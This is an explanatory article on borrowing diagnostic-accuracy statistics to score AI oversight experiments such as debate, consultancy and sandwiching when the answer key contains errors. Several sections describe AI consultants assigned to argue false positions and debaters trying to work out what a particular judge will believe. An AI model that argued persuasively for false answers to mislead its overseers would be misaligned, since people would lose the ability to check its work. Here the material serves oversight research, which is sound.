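# Can diagnostic-test corrections for an imperfect reference standard be used to score AI oversight protocols?

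## What is scored when an AI oversight protocol is tested?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more or can do more than their supervisors. Developers shape today's language models largely through human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards highly rated answers. This works only while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim as providing supervision (labels, reward signals or critiques) that stays effective after models reach roughly human-level performance.

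An oversight protocol is a procedure for a less knowledgeable overseer to judge the output of a more capable AI. The best-known example is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI debaters argue for opposing answers to a question, and the overseer, often called the judge, picks one. The proposal rests on the conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and that dishonesty therefore loses against an equally well-informed opponent. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for a randomly assigned answer that is false about half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, where a model has learned to sound right without being right.

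If the overseers in an oversight protocol cannot check the AI's answers, someone else has to, or the protocol cannot be scored. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra suggested choosing a task on which the AI outperforms ordinary people but falls short of experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the AI without expert help, and experts judge the results only at the end. This is called sandwiching because the AI's ability lies between those of the two groups. One of her examples was medical advice. A language model has absorbed far more medical research than any one clinician, along with a good deal of outdated and debunked material. The test is whether a group of non-clinicians can get only sound advice from it without asking a doctor or opening a textbook.

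This design uses experts' judgments as the correct answers, but experts are sometimes wrong. Medical statisticians often face a similar problem when they judge a new test for a disease against an older procedure that misses some cases and raises some false alarms. They have developed correction formulas and statistical models to allow for the older procedure's errors. Whether those tools can be used in oversight experiments depends on how closely the two kinds of study resemble each other.

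### The overseer as a diagnostic test

In a study of diagnostic accuracy, each patient undergoes the index test, which is the test being evaluated, and a reference standard, whose result the researchers treat as the truth. A gold standard is a reference standard without error. In a test of AI oversight, a question or a claim made by an AI takes the place of the patient, the overseer working under a given protocol is the index test, and the answer key is the reference standard. This index test includes a person, a set of rules and the particular debaters or consultant supplying the arguments, so replacing the consultant with a more skilful one makes it a different test for statistical purposes.

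*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that illustrates the usual measures. Human overseers judged true-or-false claims about COVID-19 after a debate between two AI systems or a consultancy with one. The paper reports how often they reached the correct verdict when the consultant was right and when it was wrong. Multiplying those percentages by the numbers of sessions gives the following counts for the 448 consultancies.

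| | Consultant right, by the key | Consultant wrong, by the key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer accepts the consultant's position | 183 | 144 | 327 |
| Overseer rejects it | 35 | 86 | 121 |
| Total | 218 | 230 | 448 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that a test classifies correctly, here 183 of 218, or 84%. Specificity is the same share among the truly negative cases, 86 of 230, or 37%. Prevalence is the proportion of cases that are truly positive, which the random assignment of positions put at 49%. Overall accuracy follows from these three quantities:

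accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

With these figures, the formula gives 60%, the overall accuracy that Rahman and colleagues report. Accuracy alone is a poor summary because it also depends on how often the consultant is right. If the consultant had been right nine times in ten and the overseers' sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, their accuracy would have been 79%, even though their judgement had not improved. The experimenters chose the even split in consultancy, and Michael and colleagues note that a model trained on human feedback may well be right more than half the time.

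Every count in the table depends on the key. A mistake in the key puts a session in the wrong column but doesn't change its row. If the key lists a false position as true, an overseer who rightly rejects it is counted among the 35 misses, and one who wrongly accepts it is counted as correct. The observed sensitivity and specificity therefore mix the overseer's errors with the key's, and a correction is meant to separate them.

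### What counts as a positive

Sensitivity and specificity require agreement on which cases are positive. In medicine, a case is positive when the patient has the disease. In consultancy, an equally natural choice is to call a case positive when the consultant's position is true. Sensitivity then measures how readily the overseer accepts good advice, and specificity measures how well the overseer resists bad advice. The consultant's position is distinct from the claim under discussion. For example, a consultant who argues that a false statement about masks is false holds a true position.

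In a debate between two candidate answers, neither is naturally the positive one, because no property separates "answer A" from "answer B" once the experimenters have shuffled the order. An analyst may still call A positive, but swapping the labels swaps sensitivity and specificity, and any gap between them reflects only the overseer's preference for whichever answer comes first. Experimenters treat that preference as a nuisance. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) randomised the position of the answers for human judges and, for language-model judges, ran each debate a second time with the debaters in reverse order. Without a position preference, sensitivity and specificity are equal, and accuracy alone describes the overseer. This leaves one unknown per overseer instead of two, which helps when verdicts are scarce, but an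 analyst can't use accuracy to tell a credulous overseer from a suspicious one.

In other debates, such as those in the COVID-19 experiment, the two sides argue over whether a stated claim is true, so "the claim is true" can serve as the positive. Multiple-choice questions with four options don't fit the two-by-two table. An analyst must either use a four-by-four table to record which wrong option the overseer picked, or report only accuracy.

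### Two early designs

Bowman and colleagues turned Cotra's proposal into a research plan with two nested loops. In the inner loop, non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it performs the task well. Experts then review the result. The outer loop repeats this process with different oversight strategies. The experts' role is "only to serve as a reference" for the other two parties, which is nearly what "reference" means in diagnostic testing.

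In the experiment that followed, the researchers chose two tasks that already had answer keys and scored participants against those keys, without involving any experts. One task was MMLU, a collection of four-choice questions drawn largely from practice exams at school, university and professional level. The other was QuALITY, a set of reading questions on stories of about 5,000 words, which participants had to answer within five minutes, too little time to read the story. Five people worked on each task. They all answered the same 100 questions with a chat assistant, and then a separate set of 100 without it.

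On MMLU, participants scored 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the assistant, whose own best score was 65.6%. On QuALITY, they scored 48.6% alone and 76.8% with the assistant, whose own best score was 66.9%. Combining the participants' votes, weighted by confidence, raised the assisted scores to 78.0% on MMLU and 86.0% on QuALITY. For comparison, the paper cites published estimates of expert performance of 90.0% on MMLU and 93.5% on QuALITY. Some of the experts' shortfall from 100% may be their own error and some may be mistakes in the answer keys, but we can't separate the two using an agreement rate.

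These averages cover four of the five participants on each task. The researchers excluded one participant per task who had scored much higher than the others without help (84% against an average of 57% on MMLU, 89% against 49% on QuALITY) and had also beaten the model. The exclusion fits the sandwiching idea, because someone who already outperforms the AI is no longer a non-expert, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that it creates a selection effect. It also makes the sample of overseers depend on agreement with the same answer key whose errors are in question.

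Michael and colleagues kept the gap in knowledge but created it differently. Their debaters could read the story behind a QuALITY question, while the judge saw only the debaters' arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal. The debaters were people, many from New York University's debate team, used to approximate very capable AI. A parallel set of sessions used GPT-4 instead. Each question paired the keyed answer with a strong distractor, and the researchers used only questions on which all of the dataset's untimed readers had chosen the keyed answer. After each round the judge stated a probability for each answer, then either stopped or accepted a small penalty for continuing.

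The 413 sessions fell into four conditions. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 human debates and 74% of the 96 human consultancies, a difference that just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 supplied the arguments, judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies, and the researchers detected no difference between the two.

The study also checked its answer key directly, which is rare. After each debate, the debaters, who had read the story, rated whether the answer marked as correct was correct. They called it fully ambiguous 10% of the time and leaned towards "incorrect", or were sure of it, another 3% of the time. From these ratings, Michael and colleagues estimate that a judge could score at most about 92.5%, so an accuracy of 84% is closer to the best achievable score than it first appears. The researchers also tagged 13% of the verdicts scored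 as wrong in human debates as involving a bad question, meaning one with a false presupposition or a plainly wrong keyed answer.

The judges' task was to identify the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct, and both judges and debaters knew how the questions had been produced. A judge who suspected an error in the answer key would therefore have scored better by going along with it. Most medical studies avoid this problem because they do not reward a radiologist for predicting the mistakes in a pathologist's report. Both experiments also revealed the keyed answer after each item, so overseers could learn patterns in the answer key. This seems to have mattered little in the sandwiching experiment, since assisted accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.

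### The shape of the data

Statistical corrections depend on how many people judged each item and where the answer key came from. In one of three later experiments, Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters and had human judges answer 47 QuALITY questions in the test phase. Rahman and colleagues used 121 COVID-19 claims from CheckCOVID, a dataset whose labels experts had verified against journal articles. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments such as 3D bioprinting and controlled nuclear fusion. The table covers human overseers only. The fractional and approximate figures come from dividing the published totals.

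| Experiment | Items | Overseer verdicts per item | Expert labels per item | Who made the key | Did the key-makers see the debaters' or AI's arguments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | 100 questions per task and condition | 4 (5 collected) | MMLU: one published answer; QuALITY: 5 untimed readers | Exam and dataset writers | No |
| Michael and colleagues | Roughly 60 to 110 questions per condition | 1.0 to 1.6 per condition | 3 or 5 untimed readers | Question writers, checked by the readers | No, though debaters rated the key afterwards |
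| Khan and colleagues | 47 questions | About 20 over all protocols together | 3 or 5 untimed readers | Question writers, checked by the readers | No |
| Rahman and colleagues | 121 claims | About 3.7 per protocol | One published label | Expert checkers, using journal articles | No |
| Carro and colleagues | 100 pairs of statements | About 1 per single-judge condition | None | The researchers, from published sources | No |

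The term "expert" is sometimes used loosely. QuALITY's untimed readers are experts only in that they had the whole story and time to read it. Carro and colleagues say that no domain expert verified their statements.

The verdicts-per-item column matters most for what can be estimated. Michael and colleagues gave some questions to more than one judge in three of their four conditions, to measure how much outcomes vary on the same question, but every condition averaged fewer than two judges per question. Carro and colleagues could form 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate only by pooling participants from three separate conditions. Khan and colleagues collected the most verdicts per item, about 20 on each of 47 questions, but these are spread over static and interactive versions of both debate and consultancy, which count as different index tests.

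The last column has the same entry in every row because every answer key existed before the arguments did. Under the original sandwiching plan, the entry would often be "yes", since experts would review the model's output at the end. The existing experiments are simpler in this respect than the design they stand in for, so a correction that suits them could still fail when experts judge an AI's work after reading its arguments.

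### What the corrections take for granted

Diagnostic corrections rest on assumptions that medical researchers can sometimes defend but that oversight researchers must re-examine. Methods that estimate error rates from agreement need several separate judgements of the same item. Many also need errors to be independent, meaning that, given the true answer, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. This independence is doubtful from the start when judges are rewarded for anticipating the question writer.

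Error rates also have to be stable. If an overseer is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 55% on hard ones, a single sensitivity describes neither group, and the average changes with the mix of easy and hard questions. A related assumption, taken for granted in medicine, is that nobody is trying to make the test fail. But a debater assigned the wrong answer has a strong incentive to find out what this particular judge will believe.

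The items should also be an unselected sample of those on which the protocol will be used, but the QuALITY experiments discarded some questions before they began. Finally, the standard methods are designed for categorical answers, such as positive or negative. The judges in several of these experiments gave probabilities or confidence ratings, which a threshold can easily convert into categories. But much of what people ask AI systems for, including the medical advice in Cotra's example, comes as free text, so someone must first decide which answers count as the same.

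## How does diagnostic research correct for an imperfect reference standard?

Diagnostic researchers choose a correction according to what they know about the reference standard. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson et al., 2019) reviews 209 articles and sorts the methods largely on this basis. If earlier studies have measured the reference's error rates, researchers can use algebra to correct for those errors. If nobody has measured the rates but several imperfect tests are available, researchers can combine the tests by a fixed rule, re-test disputed cases, ask a panel of experts for a diagnosis, or fit a latent class model, which infers error rates from how the tests agree and disagree.

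### Algebra with known error rates

The simplest correction estimates prevalence. Suppose experts check an AI's claims and mark 80% of them as true. Some of these are true claims that the experts rightly accepted, and the rest are false claims that they accepted by mistake:

share marked true = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Sensitivity and specificity here describe the experts, not the overseer. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, use the same equation for any imperfect reference. Solving it for prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

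prevalence = (share marked true + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the experts accept 95% of true claims and reject 90% of false ones, the estimate is 0.70/0.85, or 82%. The denominator, called Youden's index, is 1 for an error-free test and 0 for a test whose results are unrelated to the truth. As it approaches 0, the formula magnifies small errors in its inputs. The formula can also give impossible answers. If the same experts had marked only 5% of the claims as true, the estimated prevalence would be negative, because at their assumed error rates they should mark about 10% as true even if every claim is false.

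In an oversight experiment, this formula would estimate how often the AI is right. It requires the experts' error rates on the same kind of claim, which these experiments rarely measure.

Similar reasoning can correct estimates of an index test's accuracy. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares two methods for doing this, one from Staquet and colleagues (1981) and one from Brenner (1996). Both take the reference's sensitivity and specificity as known, and the versions compared assume conditional independence.

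The COVID-19 consultancies from the previous section can serve as a worked example. In that table, the top row holds a = 183 and b = 144 (total g = 327), and the second row holds c = 35 and d = 86 (total h = 121). The column totals are e = 218 and f = 230, and N = 448. Writing Se and Sp for the key's sensitivity and specificity, the Staquet formulas are:

overseer's sensitivity = (g × Sp − b) / (e − N × (1 − Sp))

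overseer's specificity = (h × Se − c) / (N × Se − e)

In the numerator of the sensitivity formula, g × Sp − b, the false positions that overseers accepted cancel out, because the key lists a share Sp of them as false. This leaves the number of true positions that overseers accepted, multiplied by the key's Youden index. The denominator is the number of all true positions multiplied by the same index, so the ratio is the overseers' sensitivity. The false positions cancel only if the key is equally likely to be wrong about a false position whether or not overseers accepted it, which is what conditional independence means here.

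Brenner's formulas combine the four cells differently:

overseer's sensitivity = (a × Se + b × (1 − Sp)) / (e × Se + f × (1 − Sp))

overseer's specificity = (c × (1 − Se) + d × Sp) / (e × (1 − Se) + f × Sp)

The table shows the results of applying both methods to the consultancies and to two medical datasets that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reanalysed. The consultancy row assumes, for illustration, a key that is 95% sensitive and 95% specific. Each cell gives sensitivity, then specificity.

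| Index test and reference | Uncorrected | Staquet | Brenner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anal cytology against biopsy (assumed 74%, 91%) | 65%, 89% | 89%, 96% | 50%, 85% |
| Fluorescence camera for deep tooth decay against visual inspection (assumed 78.6%, 99.5%) | 100%, 90% | 109%, 92% | 91%, 89% |
| Overseers in consultancy against the key (assumed 95%, 95%) | 84%, 37% | 85%, 39% | 83%, 36% |

The methods differ even on whether to adjust sensitivity up or down. Brenner's formula estimates sensitivity as a weighted average of the index test's observed positive rates among reference positives and among reference negatives. The first rate is the uncorrected sensitivity, and the second is lower for any useful test, so the average falls below the uncorrected figure. But Subtil and colleagues show that, under conditional independence, the uncorrected figure is already too low unless the reference has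 perfect specificity, so Brenner's formula moves it further from the true value.

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues simulated 200 random samples at each of several sizes, from 50 to 1,000 patients, with a prevalence of 30%. The reference was better than the index test, worse than it, or equally good. When the two tests' errors were independent, the Staquet correction gave estimates close to the true values in all three settings, although they recommend using more than 200 patients when the index test is better than the reference. The uncorrected and Brenner-corrected sensitivities were both more than 10 percentage points too low, and the Brenner correction did worse overall than no correction.

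In the consultancies, the Staquet correction changes little because the overseers were poor at telling true positions from false ones. The bias that Subtil and colleagues derive is proportional to the index test's Youden index. If half the positions are true and the answer key is wrong 5% of the time in each direction, these overseers' measured sensitivity falls by about one percentage point. For overseers with 90% sensitivity and specificity, it would fall by four. Errors in the key therefore lower the measured accuracy of good protocols more than that of bad ones, which makes the gap between them look smaller.

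For a debate between two answers with no natural positive, the correction reduces to one line. If the key is wrong on a share w of questions, independently of the judge's errors, then:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − w) / (1 − 2w)

Michael and colleagues estimate that their judges could reach at most about 92.5% accuracy. Treating the remaining 7.5% as the answer key's error rate would raise estimated accuracy from 84% to 90% in human debates and from 74% to 78% in human consultancies. But those judges were rewarded for predicting the key, so their errors are unlikely to be independent of the key's errors.

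Shared errors can make a correction worse than none. In the 2021 study's simulations, neither the Staquet nor the Brenner method recovered the true values when errors were dependent, unless the dependence was close to zero. In one scenario the index test had 80% sensitivity and specificity, the reference had 90%, and within each group the two were right together five percentage points more often than chance would predict. At a prevalence of 30%, the formulas give these results:

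- No correction: 82% sensitivity and 85% specificity.
- Staquet: 101% and 89%.
- Brenner: 70% and 81%.

The uncorrected figures are too high because mistakes shared by the test and the reference standard count as correct answers. The Staquet formula raises them further because it was designed to correct figures that are too low. Brenner published a pair of formulas for positively correlated tests, but the comparison did not include them.

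Results above 100% can also occur with independent errors. When prevalence is below 10% or above 90%, one of the Staquet denominators is close to zero. At a simulated prevalence of 1%, the mean estimated sensitivity was in the trillions. Brenner's formulas always give values between 0 and 1 because they only average observed rates, but those values can still be inaccurate. In another of the dental datasets, the Rogan-Gladen estimate of prevalence was 120%. Visual inspection had marked 92% of the teeth as decayed, although its assumed sensitivity was only about 80% and its false alarm rate about 20%. Those borrowed rates almost certainly didn't apply to these teeth. An impossible value is a useful warning, but it doesn't show whether the cause is wrong inputs, dependence or a small sample.

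Oversight experiments avoid extreme prevalence when they assign half the consultants to the wrong side, but a test on the ordinary output of an AI that is right 95% of the time would not. The estimate of specificity, the overseer's ability to catch the AI's rare mistakes, would then be unstable, and specificity is probably what the experimenters most want to know. Even with an even split, experimenters seldom know the answer key's error rates. If they can only guess at these rates, they could compute the correction over a range of plausible values. The 2019 review also describes a method by Emerson and colleagues that gives upper and lower bounds instead of a single estimate.

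### Composite reference standards

A composite reference standard replaces one imperfect test with a fixed rule for combining several. Under the "any positive" rule, a patient counts as ill if at least one test is positive. Under the "all positive" rule, every test must be positive. If two independent tests each have 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the any-positive rule raises sensitivity to 84%, because it misses an ill patient only when both tests do, but it lowers specificity to 90%. The all-positive rule raises specificity to 99.75% but lowers sensitivity to 36%.

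A more sensitive reference does not always give a better estimate of the index test's sensitivity. Subtil and colleagues analyse these two tests at a prevalence of 10%, with an index test whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. When all errors are independent, their formulas give the following results.

| Reference | Index test's measured sensitivity | Index test's measured specificity |
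|---|---|---|
| One imperfect test | 56% | 86% |
| Any positive | 49% | 88% |
| All positive | 85% | 85% |

At this prevalence, false alarms make up about half of the any-positive rule's positives. The index test correctly classifies most of these people as healthy, which lowers its measured sensitivity. The all-positive rule produces few false alarms. It misses most of the sick people, but there are too few of them to distort a specificity calculated mainly from healthy people. In general, false alarms in the reference distort the index test's measured sensitivity, and misses in the reference distort its measured specificity.

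Typhoid fever shows what happens when errors are no longer independent. Blood culture, the usual reference standard, almost never gives a false positive but misses about half of cases. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) gives a hypothetical example in which prevalence is 20%, blood culture is 50% sensitive and 100% specific, and the index test is 80% sensitive and 90% specific.

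In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 200 have typhoid. Blood culture detects 100 of them and has no false positives. The index test is positive for 80 of those 100, so its measured sensitivity is 80%, which is correct. The 900 culture-negative patients are the 800 without typhoid and the 100 whose typhoid the culture missed. The index test is negative for 720 of the 800 and 20 of the 100, so its measured specificity is 740 out of 900, or 82%. Its true specificity is 720 out of 800, or 90%. The measured figure is lower because the 80 missed cases that the index test detected are counted as false positives.

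The composite in this example combines an "and" rule with an "or" rule. It counts a patient as positive if they have a fever and also test positive on either blood culture or a hypothetical test B, which is 85% sensitive and 85% specific. Fever is 80% sensitive and 20% specific, and the full composite is 74% sensitive and 88% specific. The table shows the index test's measured sensitivity, then specificity, when its errors are independent of the other tests' errors and when they are correlated.

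| Index test's errors | Scored against blood culture | Scored against test B | Scored against the composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of all the others | 80.0%, 82.2% | 51.0%, 87.0% | 52.5%, 85.2% |
| Correlated with blood culture among the ill (0.4) | 96.0%, 84.0% | – | 53.2%, 85.4% |
| Correlated with test B (0.4) | – | 66.8%, 93.5% | 65.6%, 89.4% |
| Correlated with test B (0.7) | – | 78.6%, 98.3% | 75.4%, 92.6% |

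With independent errors, the composite understates the index test's sensitivity by more than 27 percentage points, while blood culture alone estimates it correctly. The composite comes within five points of the truth on both measures only in the last row, where shared errors with test B happen to offset the composite's own mistakes. Researchers who saw only the test results couldn't tell which row applied. Storey and colleagues note that the size of the correlation is largely unknown and that tests detecting related biological markers are unlikely to be fully independent. They still recommend a composite for typhoid, partly because a shared standard would make studies comparable. The roughly 20 studies they found that used a composite all defined it differently.

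An oversight experiment could have a reference standard much like blood culture. Suppose a fact-checker marks an AI's claim as true only after finding a source that states it outright. The checker would almost never endorse a false claim but would miss many true ones. Overseers who rightly accepted those true claims would appear to have accepted false ones.

A composite reference standard would instead combine the labels of two experts. If each expert is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent and half the claims are true, an overseer with 90% sensitivity and specificity scores 82% on both against one expert. Against an any-positive composite, which counts a claim as true if either expert does, the overseer scores 77% on sensitivity and 89% on specificity, so the composite mostly moves the error from specificity to sensitivity. The any-positive rule also makes no sense in a debate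 between two answers where neither is the positive one, and a symmetrical rule such as a majority vote needs at least three experts. Oversight experiments usually lack several expert labels per item whose errors are not shared.

### Re-testing only the disagreements

Discrepant analysis is meant to save effort by re-testing only the cases where the index test and an imperfect reference disagree. Researchers accept the shared result as the truth when the two agree, and use a third test, called the resolver, to decide the remaining cases.

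This procedure can raise the agreement between the index test and the reference but never lower it, because a result changes only when the resolver agrees with the index test, which turns an apparent error into a correct result. If an overseer matches the key on 80 of 100 questions and coin flips settle the other 20, the overseer's measured accuracy rises to about 90%, even though the flips provide no information about those questions. If the overseer and the key made the same mistake on a question, the overseer's answer still counts as correct.

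Umemneku Chikere and colleagues say in their 2019 review that discrepant analysis is typically not recommended because it gives biased estimates. Subtil and colleagues cite several critics who call it unscientific because researchers score the new test against a truth that the test itself helped to define. They also cite a draft guidance document in which the US Food and Drug Administration calls it inappropriate. Yet in Subtil and colleagues' own worked example, discrepant analysis came closest to the truth overall. With the values used above, it gives 94% sensitivity and 89% specificity, when the true value of both is 90%. That result depends on the tests' errors being independent and on the particular tests used. It also overstates the new test's sensitivity, which in medicine is more dangerous than understating it.

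AI evaluators use a similar shortcut when they re-label only the items that a model appears to get wrong. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model judges, not human overseers in debate or sandwiching. It compared JEV, an inexpensive judge that returns a verdict with probabilities but no explanation, with more expensive models, including GPT-6. To check whether faulty benchmark labels explained the differences, the team took 990 items from three benchmarks. A team member who could see neither the supplied labels nor the judges' outputs re-labelled all 163 that JEV or GPT-6 had got wrong according to those labels, along with 20 controls.

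The largest effect was on HaluEval, a benchmark where judges decide whether the supplied evidence supports an answer. Both judges had disagreed with the benchmark's label on 26 of the 240 HaluEval answers in the subset, and for 24 of those the evidence did not support the label. Substituting the human labels cut JEV's errors from 30 to 10 and GPT-6's from 32 to 4. JEV had been slightly more accurate than GPT-6, but with the human labels its accuracy was 95.8% and GPT-6's was 98.3%.

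The gap between the judges' scores is more trustworthy than either score. Each item had only two possible verdicts, so whenever the judges disagreed, one of them contradicted the label and the item went to the human reviewer. The reviewer therefore re-labelled every item that could affect the gap. The individual scores are less certain because the reviewer didn't check the other 204 HaluEval answers, where both judges had matched the supplied label. If 10 of those labels were wrong, both scores would fall by about four points and the gap would stay the same.

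Li and colleagues acknowledge that the human review covered only 183 items, "selected by judge disagreement rather than at random". The 20 controls were also too few to estimate the error rate precisely. Even if all 20 labels had proved correct, the error rate among similar items could plausibly be as high as 14%.

In an oversight experiment, the counterpart would be to send an expert only the questions on which the overseer and the key disagree. Michael and colleagues have a tag for bad questions among the verdicts scored as wrong, and using it to rescore those verdicts would be discrepant analysis. Their debaters' ratings of the key are safer for rescoring because they also cover debates in which the judge matched the key. Some proposed versions of discrepant analysis also re-test a sample of the agreed cases, but according to the 2019 review, researchers have not yet established whether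 this removes enough of the bias. Experimenters who want to use discrepant analysis would need to re-test a random sample of the agreed cases and use a resolver more accurate than the original key.

### Expert panels

A panel replaces the fixed rule with the judgement of two or more experts, who look at everything known about a patient and decide on a diagnosis. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 medical studies that used a panel. Of the studies that reported panel size, 46% used two experts and 29% used three, and the largest panel had nine. Some panels reached a consensus in discussion. In others, members first judged each case alone, then discussed only their disagreements or passed them to another expert. One cardiovascular study counted the disease as absent whenever the panel could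 not agree, which has much the same effect as the all-positive rule.

Readers often cannot tell how a panel worked. Only 36% of the studies explained how they handled disagreements, and 83% left out some key information about their methods. Studies also differed on whether to show the panel the result of the test under evaluation, which may influence its diagnosis. Of the 53 studies that addressed what the panel could see, 23 withheld that result and 21 gave the panel everything. Bertens and colleagues found no theory or practical guidance showing which way of running a panel is best.

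Of the 58 studies that described their categories, 33 allowed only "disease present" or "disease absent". The other 25 let panels express degrees of certainty, with up to six categories. A forced verdict discards information that a correction could use. Suppose an AI makes 100 claims. A panel is certain, and right, about 70 of them, and gives each of the other 30 a 60% chance of being true. If its probabilities are accurate, 18 of those 30 are true. A yes-or-no key would list all 30 as true, so 12 of its entries would be wrong. A perfect overseer would then score 88%, and the key would overstate the AI's accuracy by 12 percentage points.

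Keeping the probabilities would show roughly how many wrong labels to expect and in which direction, though not which 12 are wrong. The Rogan-Gladen and Staquet formulas require those error rates, but they would still depend on overseers not finding the same 30 claims especially hard. Michael and colleagues could estimate a ceiling for their judges because the debaters could call a question ambiguous. If the debaters had only been able to answer yes or no, the key would not have recorded that uncertainty.

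In AI oversight, the counterpart to a diagnostic panel is the expert review at the end of Cotra's original sandwiching plan. To use that review as a panel, experimenters would need several experts to each give a graded verdict on every item, and would need to record those verdicts before the experts discussed them. If they recorded only a consensus label, they would have one verdict per item and couldn't use disagreement among the experts to estimate how often the experts are wrong.

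## How does a latent class model estimate accuracy without a gold standard?

A latent class model does not need the experts' error rates as an input, unlike the Rogan-Gladen and Staquet formulas and the correction for language-model judges in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026). However, its standard form assumes that the raters' errors are independent.

The model treats the truth about each item as an unobserved category, or latent class. It estimates every rater's error rates, including the expert's, from the pattern of agreement among the raters.

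### Three raters by hand

A debate between two answers in random order gives the simplest case, because a single accuracy describes each rater. Suppose an expert, an overseer and a language-model judge all answer the same questions and their errors are independent. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the expert's accuracy is a1 and the overseer's is a2, their agreement rate is:

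A12 = a1 × a2 + (1 − a1) × (1 − a2)

Rearranging this gives 2 × A12 − 1 = (2a1 − 1) × (2a2 − 1). Call the left-hand side c12. It is 0 for two raters who agree half the time, as coin flips would, and 1 for two who always agree. Three raters form three pairs, so there are three such equations and three unknown accuracies. Multiplying the two equations that involve the expert and dividing by the third removes the other raters' accuracies:

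(2a1 − 1)² = c12 × c13 / c23

If the true accuracies are 0.90 for the expert, 0.80 for the overseer and 0.75 for the language-model judge, a large number of questions would produce these agreement rates:

| Pair | Agreement rate | c |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and overseer | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Expert and language-model judge | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Overseer and language-model judge | 0.65 | 0.30 |

For the expert, 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64. The square root is 0.80, so 2a1 − 1 = 0.80 and a1 = 0.90. The same calculation gives an accuracy of 0.80 for the overseer and 0.75 for the judge. An analyst can therefore recover all three accuracies without knowing any of the correct answers.

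The estimate is much less reliable with small samples. Suppose the overseer and the language-model judge agree on 60 of 100 questions instead of 65, which is ordinary chance variation. The expert's estimated accuracy then rises from 90% to 99%. If they agree on only 57, the estimate exceeds 100%.

Weak raters make this worse. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020), which uses the formula to combine noisy labels for machine learning, gives an upper bound on the estimation error proportional to 1/(2a − 1)⁵, where a is the weakest rater's accuracy, so the bound grows as that rater approaches chance. If the judge's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, which was the overseers' accuracy in the COVID-19 consultancies, the bound would be almost 100 times larger, although the actual error need not grow as fast.

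### The likelihood

When raters judge whether claims are true, each rater has both a sensitivity and a specificity, and the analyst must also estimate prevalence. These unknowns are connected to the data by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed verdicts for given values of the unknowns. Write π for prevalence. The probability of a particular set of verdicts on one claim is:

π × ∏ P(rater's verdict if the claim is true) + (1 − π) × ∏ P(rater's verdict if the claim is false)

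The symbol ∏ means multiplying over all the raters. If the claim is true, a rater accepts it with probability Se (the rater's sensitivity) and rejects it with probability 1 − Se. If the claim is false, the rater rejects it with probability Sp (the rater's specificity) and accepts it with probability 1 − Sp. The formula adds two terms because nobody knows whether the claim is true or false. Multiplying the raters' probabilities within each term assumes conditional independence, meaning that the raters' verdicts are independent once the claim's truth is fixed. The likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of this expression over all the claims.

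Suppose half the claims are true and each of the three raters above has sensitivity and specificity equal to their accuracy. If the expert and the overseer accept a claim and the language-model judge rejects it, the first term is 0.5 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.09, and the second is 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.0075. They sum to 0.0975, so the model predicts this pattern for about 98 in every 1,000 claims. Under the model, such a claim has a probability of 0.09 / 0.0975, or about 92%, of being true.

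The model's estimate of a claim's status can differ from the majority vote. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which two of three annotators put an item in category 1, but the model gives that category a probability of only 11%. The probability is low because category 1 is rare (20% prevalence) and the two annotators who chose it often do so by mistake, while the third is more accurate.

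### Fitting the model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a version of this model for patient records compiled by clinicians who make mistakes. Their version allows more than two categories by giving each rater a table with one probability for each combination of true category and verdict. For a four-option question, the table would show how often a rater picks B when the answer is C.

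They estimated the unknowns with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which starts from a rough guess, such as the majority vote, and alternates between two calculations:

1. Use the current prevalence and error rates to calculate the probability that each claim is true.
2. Use those probabilities to recalculate the prevalence and error rates.

In step 2, a claim with a 92% chance of being true counts as 0.92 of a true claim and 0.08 of a false one. To update the overseer's sensitivity, the analyst adds up the probabilities of being true for the claims the overseer accepted, then divides by the same sum for all the claims. The analyst repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing, a method Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure".

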